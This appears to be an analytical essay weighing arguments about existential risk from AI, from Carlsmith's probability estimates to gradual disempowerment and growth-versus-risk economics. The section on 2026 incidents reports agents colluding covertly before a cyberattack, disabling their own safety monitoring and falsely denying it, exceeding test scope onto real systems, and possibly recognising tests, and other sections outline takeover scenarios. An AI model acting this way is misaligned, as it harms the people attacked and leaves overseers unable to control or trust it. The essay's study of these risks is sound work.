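| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build AI that would never seek power in unintended ways than AI that would do so but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
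| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last figure in the table is the product of all six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and called it highly unstable. If every probability is 10 percentage points lower, the product is 1.6%. If each is 10 points higher, with the last capped at 100%, it is 12.7%. So people who disagree only mildly about each claim can reach final estimates that differ by a factor of about eight.

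Each probability must also assume that the earlier claims have come true. For example, humanity's chances of correcting dangerous AI might seem excellent in general, but they are lower if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, because those precautions are probably worse than people expected.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Progress in AI alone could account for most of the increase. The first two probabilities in his calculation are that people will be able to build such systems and that they will have strong incentives to do so. If both are treated as certain, the other four, at their 2021 values, multiply to 9.9%.

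His estimate covers only the risk from misaligned AI that seeks power, and leaves out misuse and other routes to catastrophe. Some transformative AI also falls outside his argument because it doesn't make plans. Facial recognition software, for example, could change how states govern.

### What AI systems did in 2026

The evidence for Carlsmith's account used to be mostly theoretical. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people give them, but no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power.

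By 16 October 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported new evidence that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before they broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) described two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

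Anthropic's models also broke into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases, all during tests of hacking ability. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had mistakenly connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. Only about 2% of those records showed signs of internet access that called for a closer look, so the search doesn't show that such behaviour occurs only four times in 481 million.

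The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The safeguards against hacking that Anthropic normally puts on released models were off.

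People disagree about how much these cases reveal about the models' aims. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration explained its incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later withdrew from that position. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

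The incidents provide some support for Carlsmith's fourth claim, since the models gained access that nobody had meant to give them. But the damage was a tiny fraction of the trillion dollars in that claim, and the agents may only have been trying too hard to finish their tasks. The incidents also differ from Cotra's scenario, in which Alex deceives people undetected and appears safe until it can win. An AI system that planned to wait until it could take over would have little reason to attract attention by breaking into a company. But a more careful system might leave no incidents to find, so visible misbehaviour is little help in judging whether any model has such a plan.

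Anthropic has assessed the overall danger several times. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), including Karnofsky, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company moved its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" that month.

METR reviewed the new rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and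 relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not remove anything.

This is much less reassuring than it sounds, because if a model is safe mainly because it can't do great harm, its successors may not be safe, and AI companies are trying to make their models more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good test results less informative, as in Cotra's story.

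The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates a more than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade. He judges current models to be low-risk and worries mostly about models that don't exist yet. His estimate is about as high as Carlsmith's revised one, but it covers a much shorter period and a narrower kind of catastrophe.

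Two of Cotra's assumptions now fit the facts less well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning after the incidents to improve safety. This goes beyond the most obvious precaution but is far from a pause. She also warns that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to seize control, and that good scores on alignment tests may show only that the models learned in training to do well on them.

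### Slow and governable change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a sudden transition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and laws change slowly. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about 40 years.

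Some critics of this argument think people will decide how much control to give AI systems. They argue that an employer who has seen a system fail at small tasks won't put it in charge of large ones, and that much of people's future work may consist of supervising AI. On this view, society will have time to notice and correct problems, as it did with earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they can accept the timing premise when the threshold is set at the level of electricity. They reject the prospect of a much larger and faster change in the near future. They later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect rapid change. The two groups agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed soon, and that nobody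 has solved the alignment problem. Their main disagreement is therefore about when such AI will arrive.

The modest effects that economists have found so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption. But a loss of control could happen before hospitals and insurers adopt AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works.

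It is harder to judge whether people correct problems quickly enough. The slower training at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that they sometimes do, and members of Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face attack. But ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong against a rapid transformation of the whole economy but weaker against an accident inside a company moving much faster than the rest of society.

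### AI that improves AI

Many accounts of how AI could gain decisive power rely on self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one until AI far exceeds human abilities. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), gives several reasons to doubt that this would continue for long. One is that good ideas become harder to find, as economists have also argued. For example, keeping up the historical growth in the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks can also slow the process, and energy and materials impose physical limits.

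Thorstad adds that better hardware doesn't bring a proportional gain in ability. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a chess program's rating. If computing power doubles every year, the hardware improves exponentially, but the rating rises by only 50 points a year. He concludes that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs much stronger evidence than its proponents have offered.

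By 2026 there was evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic thought AI had probably about doubled the speed at which the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the figure.

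In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is also getting harder to measure.

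Even if the figure is right, an explosion requires research to keep accelerating, not just to double in speed once. Suppose a new generation of AI used to take 12 months. If research doubles in speed and stays there, each later generation takes six months. In an explosion, the later generations take six months, then three, then six weeks. One measurement of research speed can't show which of these is happening, so Thorstad could still be right.

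The power premise can hold without an intelligence explosion, though. Carlsmith puts less emphasis on self-improvement than many earlier writers, and his argument also works if AI improves gradually. AI systems could gain a great deal of power through their numbers alone. If training a human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^15 a second, the same amount of computation used for training could run about 32 million copies for a year. Working together, these copies could be dangerous without being much more intelligent than people.

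Thorstad's doubts give reason to think some scenarios less likely, especially those in which one system suddenly gets far ahead of all its rivals. Slower improvement would give people more chances to discover a problem and stop it, which would lower the probability of Carlsmith's fifth claim, that the loss of power becomes permanent.

### The record of earlier revolutions

A more hopeful objection is that previous transformations turned out well. People today live far longer and are far richer than their ancestors were before industrialisation. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) reviews upheavals from the invention of writing to nuclear weapons and the internet, and finds that societies eventually brought each one under control through new rules and institutions.

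The record is worse than this suggests. Many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, so the agricultural revolution may have made life worse for a very long time. Makrehchi acknowledges that industrialisation often destroyed people's livelihoods before the benefits spread. He also lists the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, as a shock that states and markets absorbed. But epidemics and conquest destroyed many societies in the Americas, even if the survivors may have absorbed the shock.

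Two revolutions are also too few to rule out a serious risk. If each had carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been an 81% chance that both went well. And people can only look back on transitions that humanity survived.

AI might differ from earlier technologies in more specific ways. Factory owners needed workers, who could strike and demand better conditions, but AI that could do nearly all work would remove much of that bargaining power. Unlike steam engines, AI might also have aims that conflict with those of its owners. Makrehchi expects institutions to cope with AI's typical effects but still sees a small chance of an outcome beyond their control. Since the catastrophe premise requires only a non-negligible chance, he and the people who worry about existential risk may not disagree very much.

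### Preparing before the technology exists

Safety work done too early may be useless. Someone who tried to write safety rules for nuclear reactors in 1930 would have got almost everything wrong, because nobody discovered fission until 1938. Researchers who tried to make AI safe decades in advance risked solving problems that the real technology wouldn't have.

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky replies with a method he calls nearcasting, in which people imagine that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's and ask how they would deal with it. The resulting plans will fit fairly well if it arrives soon, and people can revise them if it arrives much later. Cotra's essay takes the same approach, building its scenario from training methods that AI companies were already using. In 2026, companies still trained their models on text and then with reinforcement learning, so research on how such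 models might learn to deceive their judges remained relevant.

Some preparation is useful whatever form the technology takes. The UK AI Security Institute needed trained staff and test procedures before it could discover how Mythos 5 behaved. The institute has since stopped providing internet access by default in its hacking tests.

But the objection has some force. Ten years after Karnofsky's post, Cotra still calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent, "to put it generously". All that work did not produce a reliable test for the danger that worried people most. The problem may be very hard, or too few people may have worked on it, and how much additional funding would help depends on which explanation is right.

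Preparation can also increase the danger. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company raises standards across the industry by building powerful AI responsibly. Amodei thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier. Calvin's list of criticisms includes the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. If Amodei is right, these investments help make the transition safer. If he is wrong, an organisation founded to reduce the risk is bringing it closer.

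## Where transformation and catastrophe come apart

AI could transform the world without causing an existential catastrophe. It could also contribute to a catastrophe without transforming the world first, though this second possibility depends partly on the definition. Under Karnofsky's rough definition, any AI that caused human extinction by itself would be transformative, because extinction is a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution, but the label might not apply until the disaster happened. Under definitions based on jobs or growth, AI could more easily be dangerous without being transformative.

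### A transformation that goes well

For AI to transform society without catastrophe, AI systems would have to do what people want even when nobody could check most of their work. It would also have to be impossible for any government, company or faction to use them to take permanent control. People whose labour was no longer worth paying for would need another income, and societies would have to remain able to notice and correct their mistakes.

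A transformation could go well even if people stopped making the decisions. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide by the career adviser 80,000 Hours to the slow loss of human influence, allows for futures in which people flourish in a society run by benevolent AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical forum post, suggests that failing to hand control to AI that shared human aims could even be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. That may be true of such AI, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a system is that trustworthy.

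Even a good outcome might lock in values or institutions for a very long time. Some researchers argue that AGI would make it technologically possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions of years, or plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors reinterpret the rules. AI systems need not age, and their owners can keep identical copies to guard against errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance per century of corrupting a particular rule, and the majority version is kept, the chance of losing the rule is about 0.03% per century, because at least two copies would have to fail. More copies or more frequent repairs would reduce that chance further.

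If the governments of 1800 had been able to make their laws permanent, slavery would still be legal in the European colonies and the American South, and almost no women could vote. Output per person might still have risen as much as it did. Most of the people in charge would have considered the result a success, and nobody since would have had the power to correct it. A transformation that locked in the values of 2040 could go wrong in the same way, and it would be an existential catastrophe if it permanently deprived humanity of most of its potential.

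Some forms of lock-in would probably be an improvement, such as a permanent and effective ban on engineered pandemics. Lock-in also isn't inevitable, because someone would have to want it and either overcome every rival or reach an agreement with them. But it could happen without hurting anyone at the time, so growth figures and measures of well-being might not reveal it.

### Sudden catastrophe during the transition

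The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe would happen through an abrupt, large-scale event. Kasirzadeh includes Carlsmith's takeover argument under this hypothesis, along with Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. In the story, the system acquires computers, which help it plan better and acquire more, and it eventually removes the people who might switch it off.

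Kasirzadeh identifies three assumptions behind such stories: a single misaligned superintelligence sets off the catastrophe, the connections between modern systems let it reach nearly everything, and no opposing force is strong enough to stop it. The stories depend heavily on the last assumption. Predators that eat too much of their prey starve, but the paperclip system faces no such limit and becomes harder to stop with each gain.

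A sudden catastrophe could come years after AI begins to transform society. AI could end poverty by 2040 and cause a disaster in 2045, and for those five years the transformation would have looked like a success. Evidence that AI has made people better off is therefore only weak evidence that the danger has passed, especially if newer systems keep replacing the ones that helped.

### Slow catastrophe

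Kasirzadeh's alternative is the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her example, set in 2040, is the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

No single AI system in this story is powerful enough to threaten humanity. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible. Criminals can hack smart fridges and mirrors and use them for larger attacks. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people no longer trust the institutions that try to restore order. Regional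 conflicts grow into larger wars.

The danger comes from the connections between systems. Suppose a society depends on five systems, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given decade. The chance that all five fail is one in 100,000 if the failures are independent, but 41% if any one failure brings down the rest. The real chance lies somewhere in between, and the accumulative hypothesis is much more plausible if AI moves it closer to 41%.

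Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Her account of how a shock could spread makes a global disaster believable, but most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, so the example doesn't support the claim that the damage would be permanent. She still needs to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

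### Gradual disempowerment

A slow catastrophe could also happen without a collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that small improvements in AI could permanently remove people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Their central idea is that these systems serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.

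AI weakens each of these needs. Suppose a government collects $1 trillion a year in taxes, $800 billion of it from workers. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI companies later paid $900 billion of that total, a strike would threaten only the remaining $100 billion. The right to vote might survive, but politicians would have less reason to respect it. A government with automated police also wouldn't need officers willing to obey. Culture could change in a similar way. A movement that told people to stop working or having children would once have died out with its members, but AI could keep spreading its message.

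80,000 Hours describes how people might let this happen without any AI system deceiving them:

1. A financial firm uses AI to trade and makes more money, or a politician uses AI advice and wins. Their rivals copy them.
2. A company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them.
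3. The systems pursue measures of success that differ slightly from what is good for people, such as how long someone watches a video. By the time the difference is obvious, people have little power to correct it.

Each loss makes the others more likely. People without wages have less money to influence politics, and a government that doesn't need them has less reason to replace their income. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses could become permanent and, in the extreme case, lead to extinction.

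*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which AI takes over people's jobs until they can't afford to meet their basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after the AI is built, from how society uses it and supports people without work, because making each model safe wouldn't be enough.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

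*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises what is probably the most important objection, which is that if AI systems do what their owners want, they would probably give a few people enormous power rather than take it from everyone. Wages may disappear, but people will still own companies, land and computers, and can have AI invest the income for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it.

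Ownership would protect people very unequally. If investments grew by 30% a year, $10,000 would become about $1.9 million in 20 years, while someone who started with nothing would still have nothing. But the owners would be human, and the post argues that the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would be unlikely to lose control, because truthful AI advisers would warn them and so few leaders could reach an agreement. The post estimates that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

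Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power isn't the same as real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he no longer decides how to spend them. A government's AI systems might serve the institution and treat its human leaders as figureheads. Property doesn't solve the problem either, because it is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A co-author added that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a century before their AI takes over. Anyone who refused could lose out to rivals who accepted.

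Another commenter pointed out that British kings didn't lose power gently. Charles I was executed, and James II was deposed after trying to defy Parliament. On this reading, the comparison fits a violent takeover better than a gradual loss of power.

As the objection says, Kulveit and colleagues don't seem to have shown how the most powerful people would lose control of AI that obeyed them. But this gap affects what the problem should be called more than whether it is an existential risk. If a few hundred people permanently controlled everyone else, humanity could lose most of its potential even though some humans were still in charge.

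Researchers also disagree about how society would respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that real people form unions and political movements, pass laws and sometimes refuse to use a technology. A slow decline would also give them time to act, and they could use AI to help.

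This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. It is less reassuring about the later stages, because strikes and boycotts work only while someone needs the participants' labour or spending. Opposition would therefore have to succeed early, when many AI users were still benefiting from it.

### AI below the threshold

Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued in 2022 that current and near-term AI could be an existential risk factor. A risk factor makes a catastrophe from another source more likely, for example by upsetting the balance of power between states or damaging the information people rely on in a crisis.

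Software that could find every nuclear-armed submarine would barely affect growth or jobs, but a country that feared losing its submarines might fire first. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 0.5% a year and the software doubles it to 1%. The chance of war within 30 years would then rise from 14% to 26%. If one in 20 such wars caused an existential catastrophe, the software would add about 0.6 percentage points of existential risk.

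Biology and chemistry offer similar cases. Kasirzadeh cites research by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which found that AI for drug discovery could also design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. The biological and chemical thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework address the same worry about chatbots, which could help a novice make a weapon even if they couldn't do a biologist's job.

Academic interest in these dangers is broad. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reviewed 86 documents and found 13 categories of large-scale risk, including AI that makes nuclear, chemical or biological weapons more effective or more likely to fail. The review describes the risks discussed in the literature but does not assess how plausible each one is.

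The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were not transformative by any demanding definition, and an attack on a hospital network or an early-warning system wouldn't necessarily require much more ability.

Jedlička describes another danger, which doesn't depend on what AI can do. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological breakthrough. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, even if its finances are sound. Similarly, a government that expected a rival to gain unbeatable AI within a year might bomb the rival's data centres. The resulting war could be catastrophic even if the rival's project would have failed.

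AI can also reduce other risks, by helping to find security flaws, detect outbreaks or design vaccines. Calling it an existential risk factor overall requires showing that it adds more danger than it removes, and nobody has a good estimate of either. The case for calling AI a risk factor is stronger for particular uses, such as submarine tracking, than for current AI as a whole.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

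The discussion so far has given little weight to the benefits of transformation, but most people would accept some danger for a cure for cancer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for much faster growth. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. Society decides how long to use the AI, and once society stops, the danger ends and people keep the living standards they have reached.

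The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption. Economists often assume a logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If a year of life is worth about six times what a person now consumes in a year, well-being is:

u = 6 + ln c

Another year of AI adds about 0.1 to u, because consumption grows by 10%. It also carries a 1% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of 0.01 × u. At first u is 6, so the gain of 0.1 exceeds the expected loss of 0.06. The expected loss grows as people get richer, and it equals the gain when u reaches 10, after 40 years. If people survive those 40 years, they are about 55 times as rich, but the chance that they die out in that time is 33%.

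Few people would take that gamble, which suggests that the curve is wrong for very large gains. Someone who already has a comfortable home and enough to eat may not value a second doubling of income as much as the first. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma). The logarithmic curve has a γ of 1. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, it adds a quarter as much. With the same starting point, the results are very different:

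| γ | Well-being | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

In another version, people face a single gamble at the start instead of a risk every year. Jones again finds that they would accept a risk of about 33% on the logarithmic curve, but only 2% or less if γ is 2 or 3.

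When γ is 2, extra consumption loses value so quickly that well-being can never exceed 7, however rich people become, and it is already 6. Instant and unlimited consumption would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven risk of death, compared with staying at today's level forever. On the logarithmic curve, well-being has no ceiling, so unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain death.

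The annual risk matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year would be 0.12, which is more than the gain of 0.1. Society would then never start using AI under any of the three curves. Experts disagree about the risk by far more than a factor of two, so the model can't settle what to do. It does help explain why people who agree on the size of the risk might still disagree about whether to take it. Founders of AI companies, for example, may be unusually willing to take risks whose consequences everyone else would share.

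### Longer lives change the answer

Jones finds that if AI also halved the death rate, people would accept an extinction risk of about 25%, even when γ is 3. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, and people who are already well off gain the most from them.

A simplified calculation that leaves out consumption gives the same figure. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year lives another 100 years on average, and halving that chance raises the average to 200. If each future year counts for 1% less than the one before, the two lifespans are worth about 50 and 67 years today. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so this person should accept a risk of at most 25%.

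Dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad for this person, but not for humanity, because cancer leaves other people alive to have children and carry on what they value. Suppose the population would otherwise stay at 8 billion for 10,000 years. If the death rate halved and births fell to keep the population constant, each person would live longer, but the total number of years lived would stay the same. A 25% extinction risk would reduce that total by a quarter in expectation. So people who give future generations equal weight should accept far less risk for longer lives than people who think only of those alive now.

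The model also assumes that society can stop using AI. At a constant extinction risk of 1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is 63%, so a plan to use AI for four and a half years makes sense only if people can switch it off afterwards. Gradual disempowerment is a reason to doubt that they could, since companies and governments might depend on AI by then.

Ruan also objects more broadly that consumption and survival leave out much of what makes a life good, including agency, relationships and meaning. This matters especially for slow catastrophes. If people lived long and comfortable lives but had permanently lost all influence over their future, that loss would not appear in Jones's model. Ruan cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that it may be best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain. Waiting delays the benefits, but it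 lets people learn how large the risk is before they commit.

### When should people start to worry?

A good transformation would also cross the threshold for transformative AI, so crossing it is not by itself a warning of catastrophe. An irreversible decision, such as permanently assigning AI systems to enforce a constitution, would be a more useful warning sign. Such a decision could deserve opposition even if the economy were booming and most voters approved.

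The threshold for transformative AI may come too late to warn of a sudden catastrophe, particularly if people measure it by economic growth. Tests of dangerous abilities can give an earlier warning. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of the most advanced AI. These measures would apply to a system that was still in the laboratory and had not yet changed anything.

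A slow catastrophe may have no single moment when it is clear that people should be warned. Kasirzadeh compares watching for one to the work of financial regulators, who monitor many institutions for signs that their problems are adding up. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people and AI have in the economy, culture and politics. Governments could begin with figures they already collect, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. They could also record how often officials overrule an AI system's advice and what happens when they do. A steady decline in the wage share of tax revenue, or in how often officials overrule AI, would be worth investigating even if AI were still years away from being able to do most jobs.

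Someone worried about AI as a risk factor has no reason to wait for transformative AI. For example, whether a country should connect AI to its nuclear early-warning system depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and how long officers have to check its output, not on how close the AI is to causing another industrial revolution.
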